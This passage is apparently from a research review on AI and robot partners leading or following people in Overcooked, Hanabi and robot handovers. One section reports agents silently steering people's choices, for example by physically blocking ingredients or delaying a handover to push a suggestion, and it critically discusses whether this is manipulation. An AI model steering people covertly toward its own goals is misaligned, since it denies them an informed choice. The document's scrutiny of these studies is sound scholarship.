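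Some of this adaptation was to the partner's skill. In one situation the researchers examined, the agent held an onion, the nearer pot contained one onion and the farther pot contained two. With a well-trained simulated partner, the agent tended to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to finish filling it. With a weaker partner, it tended to go to the farther pot and complete that soup itself. The agent's estimates of people's skill also loosely matched the experience they reported, so people may have noticed this kind of adjustment. A high rating for adaptation therefore does not show whose plan the pair used.

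### Learning to influence people from recordings

An agent that only adapts to the person can't help much when the person has missed a better plan. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) gives the example of someone who starts making a salad because the tomatoes are close by, although the robot could make the salad and the person is better at plating the main course. To steer the person toward plating, the robot could put a plate next to them or stand between them and the tomatoes.

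Hong and colleagues trained an agent to find such tactics in recordings of human pairs, without any practice games. The method, offline reinforcement learning, estimates the total score likely to follow from each action in each situation. Suppose that people who find a plate beside them serve a soup worth 40 points half the time. Being near a plate is then worth about 20 points, and so is any action that puts a plate near the person. The agent can learn this tactic even if no recorded player used it. It needs only one recording in which a player changes their mind and leaves a plate on a counter, and another in which a player picks up a plate because it is close. The training also lowers the estimates for actions that nobody took in the recordings, which might otherwise be too high.

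The researchers recorded 20 ordinary games between people and five in which one player had a secret extra job, moving ingredients onto counters. They then changed the scoring. A soup earned double in one kitchen if the human player delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people took part in the tests, which produced 30 games of 400 steps for each agent in each kitchen. The researchers' agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and two agents that imitated the recorded players, under both the ordinary and the new scoring. In one game, it left a plate near the person and went to fetch ingredients. The person put down an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup.

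In a second experiment, with the same ten people, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. Tomato soup again earned double. The agent learned to stand between the person and the onions, and to return to its own work once the person turned towards the tomatoes. It scored higher than agents that didn't estimate their partner's strategy.

Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. All the agents scored about the same with it. This is good evidence that the advantage with people came from changing what people did, because an agent that was just a better cook would have scored higher with the program too. They also point out that scores with people were much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. That is weaker evidence, since no pair can serve anything until someone has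 filled a pot and the soup has cooked.

### Committing first to a recipe

Biswas and colleagues trained NestRL to deal with partners who wait. They started with simple hand-written players, each of which made only one of three recipes. They then trained a second group of agents with these players, and this group learned to wait until the partner's recipe was clear, committing after the partner in 85.5% of episodes. They then froze the second group and trained the NestRL agent with it. The NestRL agent learned to go first to avoid a deadlock.

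When every partner could make all three recipes, NestRL committed to a recipe first in 79.6% of episodes with simulated partners it had not trained with. When it led, the partner took up its recipe 84% of the time. The pair succeeded in 88.7% of the episodes that NestRL led and 83.1% of those in which it followed, a difference that could be due to chance.

Biswas and colleagues tested five existing agent designs with unfamiliar adaptive partners. The agents succeeded in 35% to 56% of episodes after training with fixed partners, and in 68% to 92% after training with adaptive ones. Freezing each group of agents before training the next also kept them from developing private signals together. Agents that learned simultaneously succeeded in every episode with their training partners but in only 19% of episodes with others.

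The human trial compared NestRL with PACE, a method that rewards an agent for working out what kind of partner it has. The 25 participants, six of whom had never played Overcooked, first practised with rule-based partners. They then played two rounds of five 40-second episodes with each agent. A dish counted only if it contained the ingredient the person had picked up, and participants earned a bonus for each round in which the pair delivered all five dishes.

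Pairs with NestRL delivered in 79.6% of episodes, which happens to be the same figure as its rate of committing first in simulation. Pairs with PACE delivered in 52.0%. NestRL's rate also rose over the course of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. After each round, people answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| Question | PACE | NestRL |
|---|---|---|
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 6.06 | 4.90 |
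| How rushed did you feel? | 6.64 | 4.92 |
| How discouraged or irritated did you feel? | 6.24 | 4.32 |
| How successful was the team? | 3.60 | 5.48 |
| Did the agent adapt to coordinate with you? | 2.56 | 4.42 |
| Did the agent contribute proactively? | 2.92 | 4.24 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. People found the agent more adaptive but not clearly more proactive, even though it was trained to go first. This may be because an early, visible choice is easy to work with, so the person feels that the two are well coordinated. Or the agent may often have followed the person. The figures on who committed first come from simulated partners, so they don't show which happened with people.

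In the trial, PACE also differed from NestRL in both its design and its training, which had used only fixed partners. Once PACE had trained with adaptive partners, it did as well as NestRL in simulation, succeeding in 83% of episodes compared with 82%. The result with people is therefore better evidence for training with adaptive partners than for the NestRL design. NestRL's lead was useful because it got the pair started. Since all three recipes were worth the same, the trial didn't test whether NestRL could get people to give up a familiar plan for a better one.

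### Steering a team towards better play

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained an agent to move its team towards ways of playing that had earned high scores before. Their method, influence-based team steering (IBTS), begins with a pool of AI teams that learn through self-play. Each agent receives the game score plus two bonuses, one for unusual behaviour, which keeps the teams different from one another, and one for prompting its teammates to act.

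The second bonus depends on the teammate's most consequential next action, meaning the one that would most change where the players and objects are. If p₀ is the predicted chance that the teammate will take this action within the next few steps, and p₁ is the chance once the agent's own move is known, the bonus is

max(p₁ − p₀, 0),

averaged over all teammates. Suppose a teammate has a 20% chance of picking up an onion soon, and the agent raises this to 70% by putting an onion on the counter between them. The bonus is 0.5. Unlike Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus, this one rewards only an increase in one kind of response. Sheng and Paleja also tried rewarding handovers directly. Agents could then collect the reward by exchanging objects over and over without getting any closer to a soup.

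Next, the researchers trained a network to recognise which team in the pool the current play most resembled. If p(m) is the network's estimate that the play comes from team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

Q = Σ p(m)S(m).

Suppose a pool has two teams, with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If the play looks 80% like the weaker team's, Q is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. If it looks only 30% like the weaker team's a little later, Q rises to 0.75. The agent in training receives a bonus proportional to this rise of 0.25, but no penalty when Q falls. The researchers trained one such agent for each position in the kitchen, then trained a single agent to imitate them all.

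Thirty people took part in the human trial. Ten each played with one AI, and the other 20 formed ten pairs, each with an AI as the third member. Everyone played in three kitchens with IBTS and with two agents that had trained with varied partners, MEP and GAMMA. Players were not allowed to talk, and the game advanced only after every player had chosen an action.

IBTS did significantly better in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. With one person, it did better in a kitchen where onions had to pass through a long chain of steps before they reached a pot, averaging 251.4 points, compared with 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. Because there were only ten participants, the statistical result against GAMMA is possible only if at least nine of them scored higher with IBTS. With two people, IBTS did better in a kitchen where no player could make a soup alone, averaging 479.1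 points, compared with 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA.

Ten people or ten pairs are too few to rule out moderate gains in the other four combinations. But IBTS also had its clearest advantage in simulation in the long-chain kitchen, which makes the result with people more credible. An agent that learns only from the final score gets little guidance when a soup requires many steps by several players, and the bonuses provide some of the missing guidance.

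In the questionnaires, people trusted the AI teammates less than their human teammate. Sheng and Paleja conclude that a higher score is not enough to close this gap. They also acknowledge that IBTS can steer only towards ways of playing in its pool of AI teams, which may not include those people would like best.

### Choosing between an AI leader and an AI follower

All the trials so far compared training methods, so the agents differed in much more than their readiness to lead. Lobo, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *When Should I Lead or Follow*, compared leading and following directly by building three AI partners for a game. One led, one followed the person's initiative, and one shifted between the two. Sixty people played with all three.

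In Geometry Friends, a circle and a rectangle collect diamonds together, and many levels are impossible unless they cooperate. *A Game AI Competition to foster Collaborative AI research and development* (2020) describes a level where each player can reach one diamond alone and a third requires both. The pair finishes faster if each player takes their own diamond before they meet for the third. Players who agree on the goal can therefore still disagree about what to do next.

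Lobo and colleagues asked people which partner they preferred, how satisfied they were with the performance, and how warm and competent each partner seemed. People found the partners that followed their initiative warmer and more collaborative, but some preferred the leader because it was fast and independent, even though they found it less friendly. The researchers suggest that an AI leader may suit tasks with little time to spare. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on what some players liked, and people don't necessarily finish sooner with a fast partner because they like it.

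Personal goals could explain much of the disagreement. Someone who wants to clear the level quickly has reason to choose the leader, while someone who wants to enjoy working things out together has reason to choose the follower. Both would get the same number of diamonds, so a trial that records only the score would not show that their goals differ.

People may also like leading for its own sake. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes six experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what happens. Leading strengthened this feeling and following weakened it. An AI that always leads could therefore make a task less satisfying even if it raises the score.

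Human pairs often avoid fixed roles. *A Dialogue Game for Eliciting Balanced Collaboration* (2024) analyses 73 two-round games in which pairs of people solved a task through conversation. One player dominated in only about a third of the games, and in a quarter of those, the leader changed between rounds. In another 19% of games, one player led at first and the exchange then became more equal, typically because the other player was initially confused or reluctant to talk. An AI could similarly lead while the person is learning the task and step back later.

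### Whether steering is manipulation

Hong and colleagues' agent changed what people cooked by standing in front of the onions, without telling them why. A critic could call this manipulation, because the person thinks they are choosing between two ingredients while the agent makes only one of them easy to reach. Someone who found a colleague doing this at work would probably want an explanation.

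In the agent's defence, both players want a high score and know from the rules how to earn it, so a person who moves to a better plan gets more of what they wanted. People steer each other in the same way, and a cook who leaves a plate at a colleague's elbow isn't really deceiving anyone. This defence works well for NestRL, where the three recipes were worth the same and the instructions included a warning that the AI might prefer a different recipe from the person's.

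It works less well for the agent that blocked the onions. That agent's training took account of the double score for tomato soup, but Hong and colleagues designed the task around partners who treated all soups as equal. When they recorded human pairs for this experiment, they told one player about the bonus and the other only that some information was missing. A player who doesn't know about the bonus cannot judge whether to go along, even if doing so would benefit both players.

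The defence also fails when the person wants something the score doesn't measure, such as onion soup for its own sake. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that influence is harmful when the agent is wrong about what the person values, though they see it as useful coaching when the agent has information the person lacks. Their example of harm is recommender systems, which can lead people to waste time on social media and can increase polarisation. They argue that agents need to estimate their own uncertainty properly, which their agent did not do.

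Even with a shared goal, some ways of influencing a person are harder to defend. An agent that blocks someone's way leaves them less choice than one that puts a plate on the counter, which they can ignore. Hong and colleagues also hoped the influence would last, so that a person might keep avoiding an ingredient after the agent stopped blocking it. That habit could remain when the scoring changes and the ingredient becomes the better choice.

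In these kitchens, an agent could influence people only through its movements. If it could have told them that tomato soup earned double, it would not have needed to block anything, and they could have replied that they preferred onions. An AI that can talk therefore has much less excuse for steering people silently. Some robots already explain their proposals in words.

### What short games with paid strangers can show

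Short online games are a good test of whether an agent can cooperate with someone it has just met. In most of these trials, each person played with several agents in random order, which keeps differences between people from distorting the comparison between agents. The human players also behaved in ways that no designer had programmed.

The games are too short to show how a partnership develops. In the NestRL trial, each person played with each agent for less than seven minutes, and in the CECP trial, each person played one game with each agent. Over weeks, people might come to rely on an AI that leads, grow tired of it, or learn to predict it and start leading themselves. Short games also give an AI little time to use what it learns from a probe.

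Payment can make people easier to lead. Participants in the NestRL trial earned their bonus only when the pair delivered every dish in a round, so holding out for a favourite recipe could lose them money. Someone cooking at home has more reason to refuse the agent's lead. People who will never work with the agent again also have little reason to teach it their preferences, or to object to a habit that would annoy them over time.

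The way the games run can affect who seems to lead. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) explains that many online platforms send every move through a central server, which adds a delay that depends on the player's connection. An agent that interprets the timing of moves could mistake a slow connection for hesitation and take the lead. Sheng and Paleja avoided this by making the game wait for everyone, but that also removed the time pressure that, according to Lobo and colleagues, might make an AI leader most useful.

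Overcooked gives people few ways to divide the work. *From Following to Leading*, a 2026 thesis, introduces ChefBench, an extended version of the game with harder coordination problems. People used a much wider range of strategies in it than in earlier versions, and a large gap remained between the performance of human teams and teams with AI agents. An agent that can lead or follow in a small kitchen with few conventions may not recognise a person's plan in a larger one.

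## Experiments and human records in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players may interpret the same hint differently, and neither finds out how the other understood it until someone plays or discards a card. In Overcooked, by contrast, a player can often see a partner's plan, because a cook who wants tomato soup walks towards the tomatoes. A Hanabi player follows by reading hints according to the partner's convention and leads by giving hints according to a convention that the partner still has to learn.

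### One hint, two readings

Suppose Ann and Bob have built the red stack up to 2. Bob's third card is a red 3, his only red card, and Ann hints red.

Many online players use the H-group conventions, a written guide to what hints mean. Under its basic rules, a hint usually means "play this card." If the hinted card is the one the partner would discard next, the hint can mean "keep this" instead. Bob's third card isn't the one he would discard next, so he plays it and the team gains a point.

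Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, mention a different convention, in which some agents trained with Other-Play give a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. If Bob reads Ann's hint this way, he keeps the red 3 and discards his fifth card. If that card is the yellow 5, the only one in the deck, the team can no longer finish the yellow stack, and the highest possible score falls from 25 to 24.

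The opposite misreading is worse. Suppose Bob's third card is the red 5 and his fifth card is useless. Ann hints red to make him discard the useless card, but Bob reads the hint by the H-group conventions and plays the red 5 when the red stack has only reached 2. The team loses a life and its only red 5.

This makes leading riskier in Hanabi than in the two-dish kitchen, where a failed probe loses a couple of rounds and the pair can return to the old dish. In Hanabi, the team can't recover a discarded red 5, and a third wrong play reduces the score to zero. The leader also learns less from a failure. If Bob discards his fifth card, Ann can't tell whether he misread her hint or had his own reason.

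### A partner that people disliked

Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions. The players didn't know which agent was which. Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but they favoured SmartBot on all seven questions, which covered topics such as trust, understanding and which agent they would rather play with.

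Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with Other-Play. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Over three games each, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

The players' comments suggest they disliked having their hints ignored. One complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some gave up trying to coordinate with it, which made the game less mentally demanding.

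The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when they can't interpret their partner's moves.

Neither agent was built to learn a new partner's conventions, so the person had to do most of the adapting. Scores rose over the session, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adjusting their play. In that sense both agents led, but SmartBot led with conventions that experienced players already knew. The study is too small to show that the agents were equally good, because scores varied widely and a sample of 29 people could easily miss a moderate difference between them.

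### A learned partner that people liked

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and the first game with each was practice. Three of the agents had trained with Off-Belief Learning, which discourages private conventions. These three were among the best rated, and people scored higher with them than with two other learned agents, Other-Play and Any-Play. People can therefore like a learned partner, which the 2021 study had left in doubt.

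In the later study, unlike in 2021, people gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar ratings. The change may be due to the participants' experience. About two-thirds of the 2021 group were experienced players, but only 93 of the 241 people in the later study rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, and many were complete beginners. Novices had also rated the two agents about equally in 2021. The later study did not break its ratings down by experience, so this explanation is untested.

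Off-Belief agents may suit beginners because their hints depend less on conventions, especially at the first level of training, so a person can use the hints without knowing any.

Siu and colleagues emphasise a different reason, which is that people dislike moves that look like obvious mistakes. Participants could press a button whenever they found the agent's last move questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent had enough information to know that the card would not fit. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the agents, because they made this mistake at similar rates in games between AI agents, on about 1.2% of turns for Other-Play and about 1.0% for the level-four Off-Belief agent.

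A pair's score was a poor guide to how the person rated their teamwork. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the two was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Success with unfamiliar AI partners was no better a guide. Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with the other AI agents and the level-four Off-Belief agent averaged 13.5, but the order reversed with people.

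The researchers also measured how closely each move depended on the partner's move just before it. People gave the highest ratings to agents that scored in the middle on this measure. An agent that responds immediately to every move may be neglecting plans that take several turns, but a pattern across only eight agents is weak evidence for this.

Neither study compared the agents with a human partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) did so with 94 Hanabi players, as part of validating questionnaires about teamwork.

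### Human proxies built from game records

Trials with people are slow, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built human proxies for other researchers to test their agents with (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They started with 147,621 games from hanab.live, a website whose players use the H-group conventions, and trained networks to predict each player's next move.

These imitators were fragile. When two-player imitators played with their own copies, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, because one unusual move could take them into situations that were rare in the records. The researchers therefore trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human habits. This training minimises

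(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × distance from the imitator,

where the distance is larger the more the network's choices differ from the imitator's. With λ at 0, the networks drifted away from human conventions and soon played badly even with their own copies. With λ at 0.2 or 0.3, the two-player proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. They still predicted the human player's exact move 63% of the time, compared with 66% to 71% for the imitators, and they gave hints about as often as people did.

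Researchers who enter the challenge, AH2AC2, get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies. They can train on 3,079 of the human games. The proxies and the other records stay private so that nobody can tailor an agent to them. In the first two-player results, a level-four Off-Belief agent averaged 21.04 points, although it used no human data. An agent trained with a model that imitated the released human games averaged 19.41, Fictitious Co-Play 14.01 and Other-Play 13.91. Off-Belief Learning also did better than Other-Play with the 241 people, which is some evidence that games with the proxies rank agents in the same order as games with people.

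But the proxies have not been tested in games with people. They take the earlier moves of a game into account, so a strange hint can change what they do next, but they don't learn from one game to the next. A person who had lost the red 5 in two games to the same misunderstanding would probably read the next red hint differently.

The records also contain little information about how people react to a bad partner. Siu and colleagues point out in the 2025 study that an agent trained on human games probably won't reproduce the way people lose trust and stop trying. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so records of completed games can make human play look smoother than it is. The challenge is therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent can follow H-group players, but it provides little evidence about whether those players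 would learn a new convention from the agent.

### Putting the convention into words

Human players often agree on their conventions before a game. Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move from a description of the game, with and without a description of the H-group conventions. Adding the conventions raised its average score in two-player games with the proxies from 5.43 to 9.91, but it still scored zero in at least half of its 100 games.

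Newer models do much better. Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write a program with a complete Hanabi strategy that could play without calling the model again. The model could test its program only by self-play. In some runs, the model also received the text of the H-group's Level 1 conventions, with worked examples.

The researchers tested the programs with the AH2AC2 proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the H-group conventions. They set the bot to Level 1, where it averages 21.05 points when playing with a copy of itself. The table gives average two-player scores, including scores for programs paired with programs from separate runs of the same model.

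| Agent | Given the conventions? | With separate runs | With AH2AC2 proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level four | No | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

With Will-Hanabi, the written conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by more than five points and GPT-6 Astra's by almost eight, but they made little difference with the proxies. This is likely because Will-Hanabi followed exactly the rules in the text, whereas the proxies learned from people who mix Level 1 with other techniques. If so, an agent that has read a person's rulebook may still need to learn how that person plays.

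The results without the text are harder to interpret because the models already knew something about the conventions. When Chirra and colleagues tested four leading models, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling the rules, but only 42% to 75% for applying them to examples. Weaker models had trouble turning the text into a working program. GPT-5.5's average score when playing with a copy of itself fell from 16.76 to 11.40 when it received the conventions.

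Chirra and colleagues got the best results by training a neural network through self-play, to score well with its own copy, with a penalty for departing from the moves a program would choose. Their method resembles the one Dizdarević and colleagues used to train their proxies, but it uses written conventions instead of human records. The network based on GPT-6 Astra's program averaged 21.75 with the proxies and 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, slightly more than that bot scores with its own copy.

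Words also let players use conventions that strangers would be unlikely to discover during play. In a three-player move called a finesse, Ann hints at Cleo's red 3 while the red stack is still at 1. Bob, who plays next, sees that the red 3 can't be played yet, so he infers that he holds the red 2 and plays an unhinted card from his hand. Cleo then plays the 3. If Bob doesn't know the convention, Ann's hint may lead Cleo to play the 3 too early. Without the text, GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse in 0.35% of the situations that allowed one and never completed any. With the text, they started one in 43% and completed it in 32%.

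### What an agreement before play changes

As in the two-dish kitchen, the partners can talk instead of running a probe that could lower their score. Before the game, Ann could propose that her colour hints mean "discard your fifth card", and Bob could accept or ask her to use the H-group conventions instead.

Dizdarević and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues gave the AI conventions that people already used, so their experiments tested it only as a follower. The games had no human players. No one has tested whether people would accept a convention that an AI proposed and remember it well enough to use it. Because Hanabi players share one score, they may not mind which convention they use, but the experienced players in the 2021 study were much less tolerant of unfamiliar play than the novices.

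An agreement also can't cover every situation, so players still have to notice when they have misunderstood each other. One program that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without the conventions first treats certain hints as meaning "play this card". If the team loses a life by acting on that reading, the program gives such hints less weight. After a second lost life, it uses only their literal meaning.

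## Robot handovers: waiting for the person or setting the pace

Unlike Hanabi, a handover has no turn order to determine when the robot should act, such as when to hold out a plate. Both partners usually know what will be handed over, so the robot seldom has a different plan to propose. It leads by setting the pace and follows by waiting until the person is ready.

### The steps of a handover

A robot that gives someone an object can wait or go first at five points:

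| Step | The robot waits | The robot goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | It fetches the object once the person asks or is free | It fetches the object while the person is still busy |
| Present | It keeps the object close to its body until the person looks up | It holds the object out |
| Touch | It keeps still until the person takes hold | It brings the object to the person's hand |
| Release | It lets go when the person pulls | It lets go without waiting for a pull |
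| Retract | It stays until the person has finished | It withdraws at once to fetch the next object |

In handovers between people, either the giver or the receiver may go first. *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes five pairs who fetched household objects for each other. In 58% of handovers, the giver walked up and moved the object towards the receiver's hand. In 34%, the giver held it out while the two were still too far apart to touch, and the receiver reached out too. In 7%, the receiver held out an open hand without looking up. Givers did not reach out early if the receiver was paying attention to something else.

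Partners often settle the timing before either arm moves. In a second study, with 27 pairs, Strabala and colleagues could predict a handover with 89% probability from a few cues, such as the giver turning to face a receiver who was already looking that way. Megyeri, Kyrarini and colleagues (2024) found in *Using Human-Human Handover Data to Analyze Giver and Receiver Timing Relationships* that receivers plan and start their movement early. A robot can encourage this with its head alone. Ortenzi and colleagues report that people reach for an object faster when the robot uses its gaze well.

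At the release, the giver is normally responsible for the object and the receiver decides the timing. A robot that lets go first takes over the receiver's decision. Han and Yanco (2019) studied robots that do this in *The Effects of Proactive Release Behaviors During Human-Robot Handovers*. When the robot is the receiver, the speed at which it pulls away changes the forces between the two hands. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2018) report this in *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring Within Human-to-Robot Handovers* and suggest that the speed may affect when the person feels safe letting go.

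### How people wait for a busy partner

Huang and colleagues observed eight pairs of people unloading a dish rack. The giver took plates and cups from the rack and passed them to the receiver, who put them on a shelf. In one version, the receiver also had to match the pattern on each dish to a particular place, which took longer.

Givers adapted to a busy receiver by slowing their hands and, if that wasn't enough, by stopping. Over 96 such handovers, they stopped 79 times. In 35 of those stops, they held the dish in front of their own body. In 24, they had drawn back from one handover and not yet reached for the next dish, and in 17, they had reached for a dish but not yet lifted it. They waited with the dish held out only three times.

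Huang and colleagues then built a robot arm that imitates these habits. A depth camera tracks the person's joints, and the robot calculates how fast the person's active hand is moving and how far it is from their body and from the midpoint between the two partners. The robot looks up the 35 most similar moments in the recordings of the human pairs and takes a majority vote on what the person is doing. If 28 of the 35 show someone putting a dish away, it predicts "place" with a confidence of 28/35, or 0.8. It ignores low-confidence predictions. In tests on pairs whose recordings it had not used, this method was right 92% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common state.

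Receivers without the extra task took 1.36 seconds on average to bring in a dish and put it away. If the person takes longer than that, the robot slows down, and it stops when it reaches its waiting position. It chooses this position at random before each handover, favouring the places where human givers waited most often. Once the person has put the dish away, the robot returns to normal speed.

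### Proactive, reactive and adaptive robots

Huang and colleagues compared this adaptive robot with two simpler ones. The proactive robot fetched the next dish immediately and held it out, whether or not the person was ready. The reactive robot fetched the next dish only after the person had put the previous one away and was standing idle. Twenty-four people unloaded six dishes with each robot under a light workload and again under a heavy one. Under the heavy workload, each dish carried an arithmetic problem with nine single-digit numbers, and the answer determined where the dish went.

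Suppose the robot needs 20 seconds to fetch and offer a dish and the person needs 30 seconds to solve a problem. The proactive robot has the next dish ready after 20 seconds, so the pair handles one dish every 30 seconds. The reactive robot starts only when the person finishes, so each dish takes 50 seconds. If the adaptive robot waits with the dish close to its body and needs five more seconds to hold it out, each dish takes 35 seconds. If it waits before picking up the dish, the time is closer to 50 seconds.

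Under the heavy workload, pairs did best with the proactive robot, next best with the adaptive one and worst with the reactive one, as measured by completion time, the share of time both partners were active, and each partner's idle time. Under the light workload, results did not differ significantly between the robots, because people put dishes away faster than any of the robots could fetch them.

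Participants ranked the robots differently. Under the heavy workload, they rated the adaptive and reactive robots similarly, and the proactive robot lower than both for fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience. One person, still working on a problem, described "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate". Another found the reactive robot "almost too slow". The adaptive robot therefore recovered some of the lost speed without making the experience worse.

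The paper reports F statistics instead of standardised effect sizes, but readers can convert one into the other. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect explains once the other effects are set aside. For the interaction between the type of robot and the workload, it is

2F/(2F + 46).

F ranged from 10.83 to 54.70 across the eight measures, which gives effect sizes from 0.32 to 0.70, and anything above 0.14 usually counts as large. These figures show that the robot's behaviour mattered much more under one workload than the other, but they don't show how many seconds a pair saved.

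The performance measures also leave out whether people solved the problems correctly, so someone who felt hurried could put dishes in the wrong places and still help the team finish faster.

The trial doesn't show that people dislike a robot fetching things early, because the proactive robot also waited with its arm out, which human givers hardly ever did. A robot that fetched each dish at once but always kept it close to its body might be almost as fast and less stressful, but Huang and colleagues did not test one. The robot could also put the dish on a table. Ortenzi and colleagues point out that this lets receivers choose when to take it, although taking an object directly from the giver can save them effort.

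### How early a robot should start

*Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers* (Leusmann, Felder and colleagues, 2025) tested timing with the robot as the receiver. Twenty people handed bottles to a robot arm. A chime signalled the start of each handover, and the arm began moving an average of 2.4, 3.3, 4.2, 5.2 or 6.0 seconds later, depending on the condition. After every four handovers, people rated the robot's timing on a scale from too early to too late.

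A straight line fitted to these ratings crosses "right time" at 3.38 seconds. By then, the person had usually picked up the bottle and was bringing it across. People therefore wanted the robot to start before the bottle arrived, but not before they had shown what they were doing. This figure applies only to this setup, in which the arm needed another 4.6 seconds to reach the handover point. The line accounts for only 28% of the variation in ratings, so a robot that always started at 3.38 seconds would still seem early or late to many people.

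In all of these handovers, the person moved first after the chime, so the trial compared the robot's earlier and later responses to the person. It did not compare handovers started by the robot with handovers started by the person. People may notice finer distinctions than these. In *Anticipation and Proactivity*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu found in a handover trial with 24 volunteers that people could tell anticipatory behaviour from proactive behaviour, which researchers often treat as the same thing.

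### When adapting lowers trust

A robot can also adapt where it delivers an object. *Optimizing human-robot handovers* (Käppler, Mamaev and colleagues, 2023) compared a robot arm that tracked the person's hand and brought a cup to it with one that always moved the cup to the same place along the same path. Both started moving when the person held out a hand. Each robot handed the cup to 20 people, 40 times each, in four runs of ten.

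The time between touching the cup and getting it free did not differ significantly between the robots. But people trusted the hand-tracking robot less in the second and third runs, giving it 3.9 and 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.6 both times for the fixed one. They also felt less safe with it from the second run onwards.

Käppler and colleagues suggest that people found the fixed path easier to predict, which left them free to decide when to reach in. A robot that brings the cup right to the hand leaves the person waiting passively. If both partners adapt at the same time, they may also get in each other's way, as the two cooks did when both switched dishes. The explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire had no question about how predictable the robot was.

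A newer robot, described in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026), generates pictures of different ways to hold a tool, compares them with the person's hand and turns the tool to suit the closest match. It keeps tracking the hand's position but chooses the grip only once, so that its motion stays smooth and predictable. Ten of 12 people thought that it understood the task better than an earlier system did. Ratings of timing and predictability did not differ significantly, but both systems used the same motion planning, so the trial provides little evidence about whether tracking a hand lowers trust.

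### A delay that changed people's choices

In the studies above, the robot mainly affected when or where people took an object. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, 2014) found that it could also affect what people did with the object next. A robot handed 32 people five blocks each, to sort into a yellow box and a blue box however they liked. As the person took hold of each block, the robot turned its head towards one of the boxes. It let go at once for half of the participants, but for the other half it held on to the test blocks for about another second, until its head had finished turning.

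The last block was 70% one colour, and the robot looked towards the box of the other colour. Only 19% of people followed this suggestion when the robot let go at once, compared with 63% when it held on. The delay drew people's attention from the robot's hand to its head, and the average time they spent looking at the head rose from 25 to 51 seconds.

Attention may be only part of the explanation. Among people who noticed the suggestion, 10 of 12 followed it when the robot delayed the handover, compared with 2 of 6 when it did not. Admoni and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the delay as a sign that the robot meant something by its gaze, but these groups are very small. Participants also had little reason to ignore the suggestion, because no way of sorting the blocks was wrong. Someone who needed the block in a particular box might have ignored it and found the delay annoying.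 Even in this trial, a few people responded to the delay by concentrating on pulling the block free.

### An hour with a crafting assistant

*Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2023) studied handovers as part of a longer job. Twenty people each spent about an hour assembling and painting a wooden birdhouse. A mobile robot, controlled by a hidden operator, carried materials in a basket between their desk and a storage desk.

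In the preparation stage, the operator sent the robot over when the person signalled, typically by looking up, leaning forward and waving. During assembly and painting, the operator sometimes sent it without a signal, either when they expected the person to finish within the nine seconds the robot needed to cross the room or when the person needed something immediately.

When the operator expected a longer wait, they kept the robot at the storage desk to avoid pressuring the person. During painting, the robot paused at the storage desk for 40 seconds on average, compared with 16 at the person's desk. Even so, five people said they felt pressed or wanted to speed up when the robot waited for them. Eleven thought the robot had only responded to their signals, so a well-timed first move can go unnoticed. The study can't show whether people prefer handovers that the robot starts, because the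 operator acted first only when it seemed likely to help.

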